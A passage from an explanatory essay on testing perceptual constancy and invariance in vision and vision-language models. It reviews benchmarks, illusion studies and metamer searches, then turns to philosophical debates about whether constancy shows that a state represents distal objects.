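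Some scores look as if this happened. Janus-Pro-7B beat o1 on colour despite doing far worse on size, while the smaller Janus-Pro-1B scored only 0.244 on colour. Guessing on yes/no questions would give about 0.5, so a score that low suggests a preference for the wrong answer. Adding photographs of bridges that really had been repainted would show how much of the colour score comes from such preferences.

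A model could also answer some items from memory. Sun and colleagues took 25 items from classic psychology experiments, and models may have learned the answers from textbooks. These items make up only about a tenth of the benchmark, so memorising them can't explain most of the scores. The photographs may be a bigger problem, because anyone could guess without looking that a building keeps its colour between day and night. A tester could check for this by asking the same questions with no picture.

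Sun and colleagues also write that size constancy improves steeply beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters, and they compare this threshold to a phase transition. But they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, and a straight line has no threshold. They would need to show that a line with a bend or a step fits better. Two families of models in their results give the following scores for size:

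| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 26 | 38 or 40 | 76 or 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.455 | 0.378 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.545 | 0.378 | 0.558 | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.782 |

InternVL2 improves sharply between 2 and 4 billion parameters and then stays flat. InternVL2.5 improves between 8 and 26 billion, consistent with the threshold, but improves more between 38 and 78 billion.

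The evidence for a developmental order is also weak. Sun and colleagues argue that models seem to follow the same order as infants, who they say acquire shape constancy before colour and size constancy. But the shape items may be easier. The order also varies between models, since o1 did much better on size than on colour and Janus-Pro-7B did better on colour than on shape. Even *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which presents the larger benchmark that ConstancyBench comes from, puts all perceptual constancy in a single stage of infancy.

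Li and colleagues also tested people, who got 90.7% of the constancy questions right, compared with 87.8% for o1 and 81.2% for GPT-4o. Across the whole benchmark, the models' accuracy rose by over 6% when the prompt described the concept being tested, so part of their difficulty was in identifying that concept.

They paired 45 of the benchmark's items with altered versions that had the same question but the opposite answer. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. Unlike people, almost no model did equally well on both. The 45 pairs cover many abilities besides constancy, so they provide little evidence about constancy itself, but all of ConstancyBench would benefit from pairs like these.

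### A newer test with materials

The models tested in ConstancyBench date from 2023 to early 2025, and nobody seems to have published its results for the models of late 2026. The closest recent test is of a different property, an object's material. For *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) rendered objects in 135 materials that differed in texture, roughness and how metallic they were. In the basic task, people and 12 models chose which of two objects had the same material as a reference object. The two objects had the same shape and lighting as each other, but differed from the reference in either shape or lighting.

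This format is much better than a question whose answer is always "no", because a model that ignored material would score about 50%. When the lighting changed, people scored 77.3% and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 79.9%. When the shape changed, people scored 83.1% and the model scored 74.1%. The older LLaVA-1.6 scored 49.9%, so models have improved a lot.

The test still doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B corrects for lighting. The correct candidate may also look more like the reference in the picture, in which case a model could choose it by comparing the images alone. A stricter test would include a wrong candidate whose image matches that of the reference, as the turquoise sample did for the hawkmoths.

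Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also found that adding context images helped both people and models on the comparisons each had found hardest. But items picked for their low scores tend to do better on any second test. Across all comparisons, accuracy was slightly lower with context images, falling from 80.2% to 77.3% for people and from 77.0% to 74.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

People did better than every model at matching, but Gemma-4-31B did better than people at judging whether two objects had the same material (71.2% versus 63.3%). Lighting, shape and material could all vary at once in the second task, so the different question may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

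### Rotation and scale with familiar and unfamiliar pictures

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the same content after a simple change to the image. They showed six models two pictures and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half of the pairs and a rotated copy of something else in the rest, so guessing would score 50%.

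The pictures were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, along with printed and handwritten English letters and 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. The table gives accuracy for four of the models:

| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% | 77.7% | 50.3% |
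| Paintings | 99.5% | 94.2% | 63.5% | 50.1% |
| Cartoons | 98.2% | 90.3% | 70.1% | 50.3% |
| Sketches | 92.3% | 86.5% | 57.3% | 50.4% |
| Printed English letters | 74.3% | 89.3% | 52.7% | 50.1% |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8% | 68.3% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% | 54.2% | 51.0% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar content and lack a robust grasp of geometry. Their scale test supports this. The second picture showed a character at 10% to 90% of its original size, and all six models scored above 95% on English letters but only 74% to 83% on the characters from 50 scripts.

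The rotation results support it less well. The two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on handwritten English than on the 50 scripts, although English letters are far more familiar. Photographs contain more colour and texture than sketches, so a model could match them without recognising what they show. The researchers also turned the photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees but the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so differences between the two sets of results may partly reflect the angles. Testing colourful photographs of unfamiliar things, such as patches of lichen, would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of visual detail.

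Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 50% because it answered "no" to almost every question, not because it was guessing. It accepted only 0.5% of the rotated photographs, although it named the objects in the same photographs perfectly. Its score would have been close to 0 on a benchmark with only rotated pairs and perfect on one with only different pairs.

### Altered illusions

The two central circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion are the same size, and the figure is so famous that a model can say so from memory. To test for this, a researcher can enlarge one circle and leave the rest of the figure unchanged.

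Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this for 27 classic illusions with 15 models. (They are a different group from the one behind ConstancyBench.) They asked both whether the two things were the same and whether they were different, and counted a model as right only if it got both questions right. This catches models that answer "no" to everything. The results for four models were:

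| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 48.1% |

GPT-5's near-perfect score on the originals therefore doesn't show that it compared the circles. Altering the pictures also made them harder in general, so the researchers repeated the test without the misleading surroundings. GPT-5's accuracy then fell less, from 96.6% to 52.2%. The drop with the surroundings was 1.97 times as large, which the researchers take as a sign that memory overrode what was in the picture. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the ratio was 0.23, and they conclude that it relies on perception first.

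The last column of the table casts doubt on the conclusion about Haiku. A model that always answered "same" would get 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions, and one that guessed at random but kept its two answers consistent would get about 50% on each. Both would average 50%, and none of the 15 models averaged above 48.5%. Much of the difference between Haiku and GPT-5 could therefore come from how often each answers "same".

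Varying the strength of the alteration gives better evidence. As the real difference in the altered illusions grew, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on them rose from 22% to 40%, so the picture had some influence on its answers. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5%.

The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions rose 64 points, which they interpret as a sign of a visual ability that memory had been suppressing. But its accuracy on the originals fell 84 points. Switching from "same" to "different" on nearly every picture would produce both changes, so they aren't good evidence that the instruction made GPT-5 look more carefully.

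In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew new versions of 25 illusions, along with versions that reversed the misleading parts and controls that left them out. He asked the models about each picture in eight ways and collected 460,800 answers.

Sonnet's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It gave the answer that fits the illusion less than 1% of the time when asked which line is actually longer, but 87% to 89% of the time when asked which line looks longer, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. Arend and Reeves found that instructions had a similar effect on people's colour matches, so neither wording is simply the correct one, and a tester has to decide whether to ask about the object or its appearance.

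Some of these answers did depend on the picture. When Sonnet could think before answering and chose a side, it chose the one predicted by the illusion 85% of the time. Reversing the misleading parts switched the predicted side, so a fixed preference for "top" or "left" would give only 50%. But in the controls for the Kanizsa illusion, where the shapes that normally suggest a triangle faced outwards, both models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. They seem to have answered from that figure's general appearance.

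Watanabe's experiment can't show that the newer models have overcome GPT-5's problem, because he included real differences in length or size only in controls without the misleading parts. In the illusions themselves, "equal" was still the correct answer, so a model could have remembered it. To find out, someone would need to give Sonnet 5.5 the altered illusions that GPT-5 failed.

### Cannot see it or cannot say it

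Animal researchers have long dealt with tests that make an animal look less able than it is. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of tests for object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, in dogs. In one task, the experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, so researchers at first concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

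Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar mistake with language models, which seemed bad at adding large numbers partly because they receive digits in irregular groups. They warn equally against the opposite mistake, which people made when they thought the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic, although he was following his owner's unconscious cues. So testers shouldn't assume that a failure shows a lack of ability, but they also shouldn't keep changing the test until the model passes.

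A simple check is to ask the model the same question about an obvious case. Watanabe's controls included lines and discs that differed in size by 10%, and Sonnet picked the larger one at least 99% of the time, so it could process the question and report a difference of that size. If a model fails this check, we can learn little about constancy from its failure on the harder pictures.

Another check is to explain the task differently. When Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two labelled examples from other scripts, it recognised 73% of rotated Braille characters, up from 8%, and still correctly rejected 92% of different characters, down from 100%. The model could therefore detect most of the matches it had originally missed.

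The tester has to report both of these shares. When given a picture of characters at four angles, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 87% of rotated Malayalam characters instead of 2%, but it correctly rejected only 23% of the different ones. Its accuracy rose only from 51% to 55%, so it was mainly answering "yes" more often. Qiu and colleagues describe such models as over-eager. That description doesn't fit Qwen3-VL-8B on a script called Tengwar, where the same kind of picture raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%.

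When Qiu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B two identical copies of a character from the 50 scripts, it identified them as the same only 63% of the time. Identical pictures should produce identical features, so the encoder can't have caused this failure. Their evidence about rotation is weaker. They report that encoder features stay similar when a character is rotated, but the features of different characters might be just as similar.

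In most cases, the tester has to look inside the model with probes and interventions, as Lee and colleagues did for the direction of motion. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. They used a little-known illusion that none of the models they asked could name, in which a short sloping line points at the top dot of 11. People typically think it points four or five dots down, and only 6 of 131 answered correctly. Five models erred in the same direction as people.

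A linear probe on the encoder's features located the right dot with an average error of about 0.7 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top. The researchers also checked which digit the language model ranked highest at each layer. The correct answer, 1, ranked highest in the middle layers, but 5 replaced it in the late ones. They conclude that the model has the right answer and then overwrites it with a human-like error.

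That would be a clear case of a model that represents something it can't put into words, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The right answer in the test picture was always the top dot, so the 1 in the middle layers might be a default digit rather than the result of following the line. A model that tends to guess the middle of a column when uncertain would make the same error. The probe itself may also have learned to work out the dot from the line's angle. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a line that points at a dot in the middle, such as the eighth. If the middle layers then favoured 8, their explanation would be much more convincing.

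## Searching for the changes a model ignores

Every test so far began with a change that somebody chose, such as new lighting, a greater distance or a turned camera. Such tests can't reveal an invariance to a change that nobody thought to try. For example, a network that recognises cups of every size and colour might also give the same response to an image that looks to people like television static, and tests of size and colour wouldn't reveal this.

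The alternative is to run the test backwards. The tester fixes the response and has a program look for other images that produce it:

1. Choose a reference image, such as a photograph of a cup, and a layer or unit of the model.
2. Record the response there.
3. Start from a different image, often random noise.
4. Alter this image little by little, keeping the changes that bring its response closer to the recorded one. Some methods also push the image away from the reference.
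5. When the responses match, compare the two images.

Any difference that remains is one that the model ignores, at least in that layer and in combination with the other differences.

### Model metamers

This kind of search can produce a network's metamers, which are different images that the network treats as the same. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study by Feather and others, which found that a network's later layers shared no invariances with people, while its earlier layers shared some. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later tested many more networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

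For each photograph, they recorded the activity of a whole layer. They then started from noise and used gradient descent to adjust every pixel so that the layer's activity moved closer to the recorded pattern. They kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than the activities of two random images match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. In these networks, two images that match in one layer also match in all later layers, but they can differ in earlier ones.

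People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise things, people should have found its metamers easy to sort. Metamers from early layers were easy to sort because they looked much like the original photographs. But in all ten standard networks, people did worse on metamers from later layers, and for the last layers they did little better than chance. Many of these images looked like noise to people, although the networks recognised them as accurately as they recognised the photographs. Four self-supervised networks, which were trained without labels, gave similar results, so labels aren't the cause.

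People recognised a network's metamers more often if the network had undergone adversarial training, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. In adversarial training, researchers keep making such images and train the network to give the original answer. Training with random changes of the same size didn't make the metamers easier to recognise.

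The rules of the search also affect the result. Nanda and colleagues asked people whether each final image looked more like the reference photograph or the noise the search started from. With no extra rules, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 5.3% for a standard one. When the researchers added a rule that pushed the image to look different from the photograph, almost no network seemed to share people's invariances. This shows that every network they tested has some invariances that people lack, but searching with this rule is a poor way to compare networks. By contrast, a rule that favours smooth images can hide strange invariances.

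Passing the metamer test means little by itself because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that merely copied its input would pass.

### Do networks share their invariances?

Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were mostly hard for other networks too. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are specific to a single network. This also counts against the idea that the noise contains a hidden object that networks in general can detect and people can't. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports their conclusion, reporting that matching the responses of several networks at once can produce recognisable images even for late layers.

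*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found more overlap. It fitted 80 networks from 15 design families to brain scans, so that each network predicted activity in two visual areas. It then generated 9,000 metamers, each designed to keep one family's predictions nearly the same, and measured how much the other families' predictions changed. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between unrelated photographs, the change averaged 0.09 within a family and 0.41 across families. Transfer between two families was often better in one direction than the other, and this pattern was stable across images.

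These results don't contradict those of Feather and colleagues. Predicting activity in two visual areas is a different task from recognising objects, and fitting all the networks to the same brain data may have made them more alike.

People might also have peculiar invariances, which would make the networks' failure less serious. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this, because the search needs access to the system's internal activity. Recent work uses people's judgments instead. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) asks people whether a generated scene is the same as one they saw earlier, and *MAME* uses people's feedback to guide the search.

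### Stretch-and-Squeeze

The basic metamer search allows the image to differ from the reference but doesn't try to increase the difference. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method introduced in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), looks for an image that is as different as possible from the reference in one layer (the stretch) while a chosen unit in a later layer keeps nearly the same activity (the squeeze).

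The search needs no gradients and works like selective breeding. A separate network, the generator, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, the program makes 50 pictures, runs them through the network being tested and ranks them on both goals. It then uses the best 30% to produce the next 50, and the search runs for up to 500 rounds.

Tausani and colleagues mostly held the activity of output units, such as the one for cups, in a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The changes they found depended on where they stretched:

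- Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast.
- Stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour.
- Stretching a late layer tended to change the object's pose or the number of objects.

For the adversarially trained network, stretching the pixels reduced the unit's activity by 34% on average, a large drop for images that are supposed to leave it unchanged. But the reference image was designed to excite the unit as strongly as possible, and most of the new images still excited it about as much as the top 0.1% of photographs do. A bigger limitation is that the search constrains the activity of only one unit. An image that keeps the cup unit active could excite the bucket unit even more, and the network would then classify it as a bucket.

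Next, the researchers started from photographs in 12 categories and tested whether 25 people and several other networks could recognise the resulting images. They also made metamers from the same photographs. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained observer networks, whose accuracy was closest to people's. Guessing would score about 8%.

| Images | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
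|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers of the standard network | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
| Metamers of the adversarially trained network | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard network | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarially trained network | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

The two methods show opposite trends for the standard network, but the columns also have opposite meanings. A late-layer metamer matches the photograph in the late layer, whereas a late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze image differs from the photograph as much as possible in that layer.

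Some of the standard network's trend may come from unfinished searches. In the main experiment, 87% of its pixel searches ran out of rounds before reaching the target activity, compared with 6% of its late-layer searches. But 63% of the adversarially trained network's pixel searches also ran out of rounds, and people recognised that network's pixel-stretched images best.

People found the adversarially trained network's images harder to recognise as the stretched layer got deeper. Tausani and colleagues say in their summary that this training "fails to increase the interpretability of high-level invariances". That's too strong, since people still recognised these images more often than the standard network's, even for the late layer. Recognition also didn't decline with another kind of adversarial training, at least when similarly trained networks, rather than people, classified the images.

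The researchers also tested two vision transformers, one of them from CLIP. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and gave images that other networks recognised poorly. Stretching the middle and late layers gave images that were easier to recognise and hard to tell apart. This fits the view that transformers process images in less distinct stages than convolutional networks, but the researchers didn't test people on these images.

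Because the method needs only responses, it could in principle work on an animal's neurons. In a simulation of such an experiment, it gave similar results with only 100 of a layer's 200,704 units. Nobody has yet reported trying it in a living brain.

### When a model ignores too much

Models sometimes ignore changes that alter the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing just 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a classifier with excessive invariance still labels it a 3.

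Suppose a tester gives two imperfect classifiers the original digit and two altered versions:

| Picture | Right answer | Oversensitive classifier | Overly invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 with faint noise | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 redrawn as a 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A less accurate classifier can get a higher invariance score. If the score is the share of altered pictures that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, the overly invariant classifier gets 100% and a perfect one gets only 50%.

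Tramèr and colleagues changed a few pixels in images of digits and kept the images that people now read as a different digit. An ordinary network gave the same answer as people on 80% of these, but a network designed to tolerate changes to a few pixels did so on only 38%. The second network would score higher on a test that counted how often a network's answer stayed the same after the change.

Even a mathematical guarantee can mislead in this way. A proof showed that another network would keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with the labels people gave the altered digits only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes this small never turn one digit into another.

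Jacobsen and colleagues found a more extreme case using a network that can run in reverse. It turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers that determine the label and many more that don't affect it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave all 1,000 categories exactly the same probabilities as for the first. They attributed much of this to the usual training objective, which rewards the right label but doesn't require the network to use all the features that are relevant to it.

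Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, but it also makes networks ignore a redrawn digit. One reason for these seemingly conflicting results is that the digit networks learned to tolerate changes large enough to alter the digit. Tramèr and colleagues note that nobody could train networks to tolerate such large changes in ordinary photographs, so the harm might not show up there yet. They also found some harm with smaller tolerances. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

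### Do such strange images matter?

A robot that picks up cups will probably never encounter a metamer that looks like noise, so its owner could reasonably care more about how it handles ordinary cups in bad light.

Synthetic images may also mislead us about how a network processes ordinary ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) found that networks process photographs along largely different paths from images made to excite a unit as strongly as possible. This worry applies less to metamers, because a metamer produces nearly the same activity as a photograph from the matched layer onwards, so only the earlier layers can be processing it in an unusual way. It applies more to Stretch-and-Squeeze, which matches only one unit.

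A search for changes a model ignores can also end in a natural-looking image. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, choosing steps that kept the network confident that the image showed a goose. The final image looks like an ordinary terrier, but the network still labels it a goose.

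I don't think this answers the objection, because the terrier contains a faint, carefully calculated pattern that no camera would record.

Unedited photographs are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to synthetic images. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses pairs of photographs that differ visibly but have very similar CLIP features. Researchers selected these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that small or off-centre objects can "vanish completely" from CLIP's summary of an image. Its method describes the summary with as few concepts as possible, so it could miss an object that is only weakly encoded. Training a probe to detect the object would help check this.

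Synthetic images are still useful for suggesting what to test next. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) generated images to match the CLIP features of real photographs, and one showed a wolf with its body parts wrongly connected. CLIP's features may depend little on how an animal's parts fit together, or the generator may be bad at drawing wolves. To find out, a tester could render a normal wolf, one in a new pose and one with a leg attached in the wrong place, making sure the two changes alter about the same number of pixels. If the misplaced leg changes CLIP's features much less than the new pose does, CLIP probably has a real invariance that few people would have thought to test.

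## Whether a passed test shows that the model represents the thing and not its image

If a model passes a constancy test that controls for all known correlates, its response tracks the colour or size of the object in front of the camera. To say that the model represents that colour or size is a further claim, because a state that represents something is about it and can be wrong about it. Tracking alone doesn't settle what a state is about, which philosophers call its content, because any response that tracks a surface through its image also tracks something in the image.

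### How far out, and which property

When a worm crawls past a toad, it changes the light at the toad's eye. The light forms a pattern on the retina, and signals travel along the optic nerve to the midbrain, where cells called T5(2) become active. Their activity correlates with prey, with small dark things that move lengthways, with a kind of pattern on the retina and with a kind of light at the eye, so it isn't obvious which of these the activity represents.

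Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, splits this puzzle into two problems. One, which philosophers call the distality problem, is how far out along the chain of causes the content lies. A dragonfly's brain cells might represent a mosquito or only the light it reflects into the eye. The other is which property of the object the cells represent, since the same mosquito is small, black and nutritious.

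A constancy test bears only on the distality problem. Moving a worm nearer or farther can separate the worm from its image, but it can't separate being a worm from being food, because the worm is food at every distance. Other changes can help with that. As Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement activates the toad's cells, while food without them does not. The philosopher Karen Neander therefore thinks that the cells represent a small, elongated object moving lengthways. Others think the content is a worm or an edible snack, according to Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*

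Measuring information won't solve the distality problem, which is whether the cells represent the worm or its image on the retina. The cells respond to the worm only through the retina, so they carry at least as much information about the retinal pattern as about the worm. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* includes this problem among its four objections to theories that base content on information.

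Such theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually trigger a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light triggers it too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, its content is "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the state is never wrong.

### Burge's argument from constancy

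In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity, such as an amoeba's response to light. Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, set out his reasoning at length. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The pattern at the eye fits many different scenes, so it can't determine by itself what is out there.
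2. A constancy mechanism gives one response to many different patterns when the same distal property lies behind them. It does so automatically, by favouring the causes that are normal in the animal's surroundings.
3. Its responses therefore separate what is out in the world from what is happening at the animal's own sensory surface.
4. A state that separates these can be right or wrong about the world.
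5. Such a state is therefore a perceptual representation.

On this view, a mistake happens when conditions are abnormal and the mechanism responds as if the usual cause were there. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge is sure that constancy is sufficient for perception but only conjectures that it is necessary.

Burge doesn't think biological usefulness can explain accuracy. An animal whose predator detector goes off far too often may survive better than its rivals, even though the detector is usually wrong. Schulte (2015) disagrees in *Perceptual representations*, arguing that a theory based on biological function can accommodate Burge's insights.

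Burge's account does not show that constancy alone is enough for a network to perceive. The constancy mechanisms he describes don't require reasoning, so a network could have one. But he also holds that perceptual states belong to the whole animal and help it to eat, find its way and mate, and an image classifier does none of these things. The scope of his criterion is also in some doubt, since Schulte (2021) argues in *The nature of perceptual constancies* that the standard definitions of constancy are too thin to settle the debate about it.

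### Is constancy so different from shivering?

Adams and Maher draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy is not enough for representation. One of their examples is shivering, which has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped. It can misfire, since an animal might shiver when its temperature is normal. Burge counts shivering as a mere response and the exercise of a constancy mechanism as a representation. But both have a function and can misfire, so the main difference seems to be that shivering concerns something inside the body and constancy something outside it. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter so much.

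They also deny that a constancy mechanism separates appearance from reality. The trapezoid that a square table casts on the retina is as real as the table, so the mechanism distinguishes between two real things, the nearby trapezoid and the distant table.

Burge could reply that the variation in between matters, because the response stays matched to the table while the retinal image changes. Adams and Maher answer with the example of a sphere, whose image has the same outline from every side. It would be odd if people represented cubes but not spheres. The example is rather weak, though, because the mechanism that handles the sphere also handles cubes, and a sphere's image still changes in size and shading.

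Adams and Maher also object that a system represents in its own right only if it can change its behaviour in response to its own errors. A person who should be quiet can notice this and stop talking, but if a window should be shut, somebody else has to notice and shut it. Constancy mechanisms usually produce a compromise between the distal property and the proximal stimulus, and they can't correct this themselves. So if we call the compromise inaccurate, we are judging it by our own standard.

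This view leaves room for representation without human-like thought. Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys might qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. A constancy mechanism could then represent as part of a larger system that corrects errors. A network with frozen weights would seem to fail this standard, though it might pass when considered together with the program that trains it. Burge would probably consider the standard too strict, since a toad can misjudge a worm even when neither the toad nor anyone else can correct the mistake.

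### Schulte's solution to the distality problem

Schulte starts from teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its function. A trait's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped ancestors with hearts to survive. In Neander's version, a state is about worms if the mechanism that produces it has the function of doing so in response to worms.

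The distality problem arises again here. The toad's visual system helped toads survive by responding to worms, and it responded to worms by responding to patterns on the retina. Selection favoured both responses, so the system has both functions.

Neander replies that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not the other way round, and that the toad's cells represent what lies at the far end of this relation, the worm. Schulte offers a counterexample in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so on Neander's account the toad's cells would represent potassium. Neander doesn't want this result, because she thinks perception represents only the outward features of things.

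In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Schulte proposes that constancy does the work instead. Balthazar and Garson both describe the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A perceptual state represents its normal cause, the kind of cause that was present whenever the mechanism did what selection favoured it for.
2. A constancy mechanism produces the same state from very different patterns on the retina. An object 1 cm high might cover 2 degrees of the toad's view when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close.
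3. So no single retinal pattern is present in all the normal cases.
4. The object itself is present in all of them.
5. So the state represents the object.

The content must also be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least like an arbitrary list. This rules out "retinal pattern 1, or pattern 2, or pattern 3" and so on. And it must be the most immediate of the natural causes, so the content is the red speck rather than the potassium.

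Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the toad may be a poor example of it. For an object 1 cm high, those angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. In Ewert and colleagues' recordings, the midbrain cells followed visual angle, but the toads' behaviour did not. If the same is true in toads that are free to move, the argument might support attributing distal content to some later state, but not to these cells. The same caution applies to a single feature inside a network.

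Balthazar adds that the mechanism must have dealt with varied stimulation during selection. If a toad's ancestors had always met worms at one distance, the retinal pattern would have been as constant as the worm. The control network Deep65 had a similar history, since it was trained under a single daylight. Even if it had shown colour constancy, Schulte's argument wouldn't apply to it.

### Garson's three objections

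Garson thinks that Schulte is on the right track but that the philosopher Fred Dretske had a better solution in 1986. Suppose a kangaroo rat has an internal state that either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can trigger. The snake is the only non-arbitrary choice for what the state represents, because the sight and the sound trigger it equally well.

Garson's first objection is that a constancy mechanism is just one way of getting from many stimuli to one state. Schulte's argument would work equally well for the rat, so he has no reason to require constancy in particular. Schulte could answer that he is only explaining perception within a single sense, such as vision. Garson prefers the more general theory, but the choice makes little difference to someone testing a model that receives only images.

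Garson calls the naturalness condition ad hoc. Without it, the toad's state could represent a long list of retinal patterns, and Schulte stipulates that it doesn't. Dretske points instead to animals that can learn new signs. If the kangaroo rat can also learn to recognize a snake by its smell, no fixed list of stimuli gives the state's content, because the list can always grow.

The third objection is that immediacy determines which property the toad represents, not how distal the represented object is, since the red speck and the potassium both belong to the same insect. This seems right, but it shows only that Schulte's theory does more than solve the distality problem.

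Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are misdirected. He also argues that Dretske's alternative faces an empirical problem and has trouble with functions that change. Dretske's alternative helps only with creatures that can learn new signs, which an encoder with frozen weights can't do. Ruling out a long list of pixel patterns as the encoder's content would therefore require either Schulte's naturalness condition or counting the training process as part of the system.

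### Why colour constancy may leave content unsettled

Balthazar's main objection concerns how constancy mechanisms work. Suppose an animal sees two surfaces side by side, one that reflects all the light that falls on it and one that reflects half. Its visual system, like the white-patch method, treats the brightest surface as white and judges everything else in proportion.

| Light falling on A and B | Light from A | Light from B | What the animal sees |
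|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 3 | A white, B mid-grey |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A white, B mid-grey |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B white, A grey |

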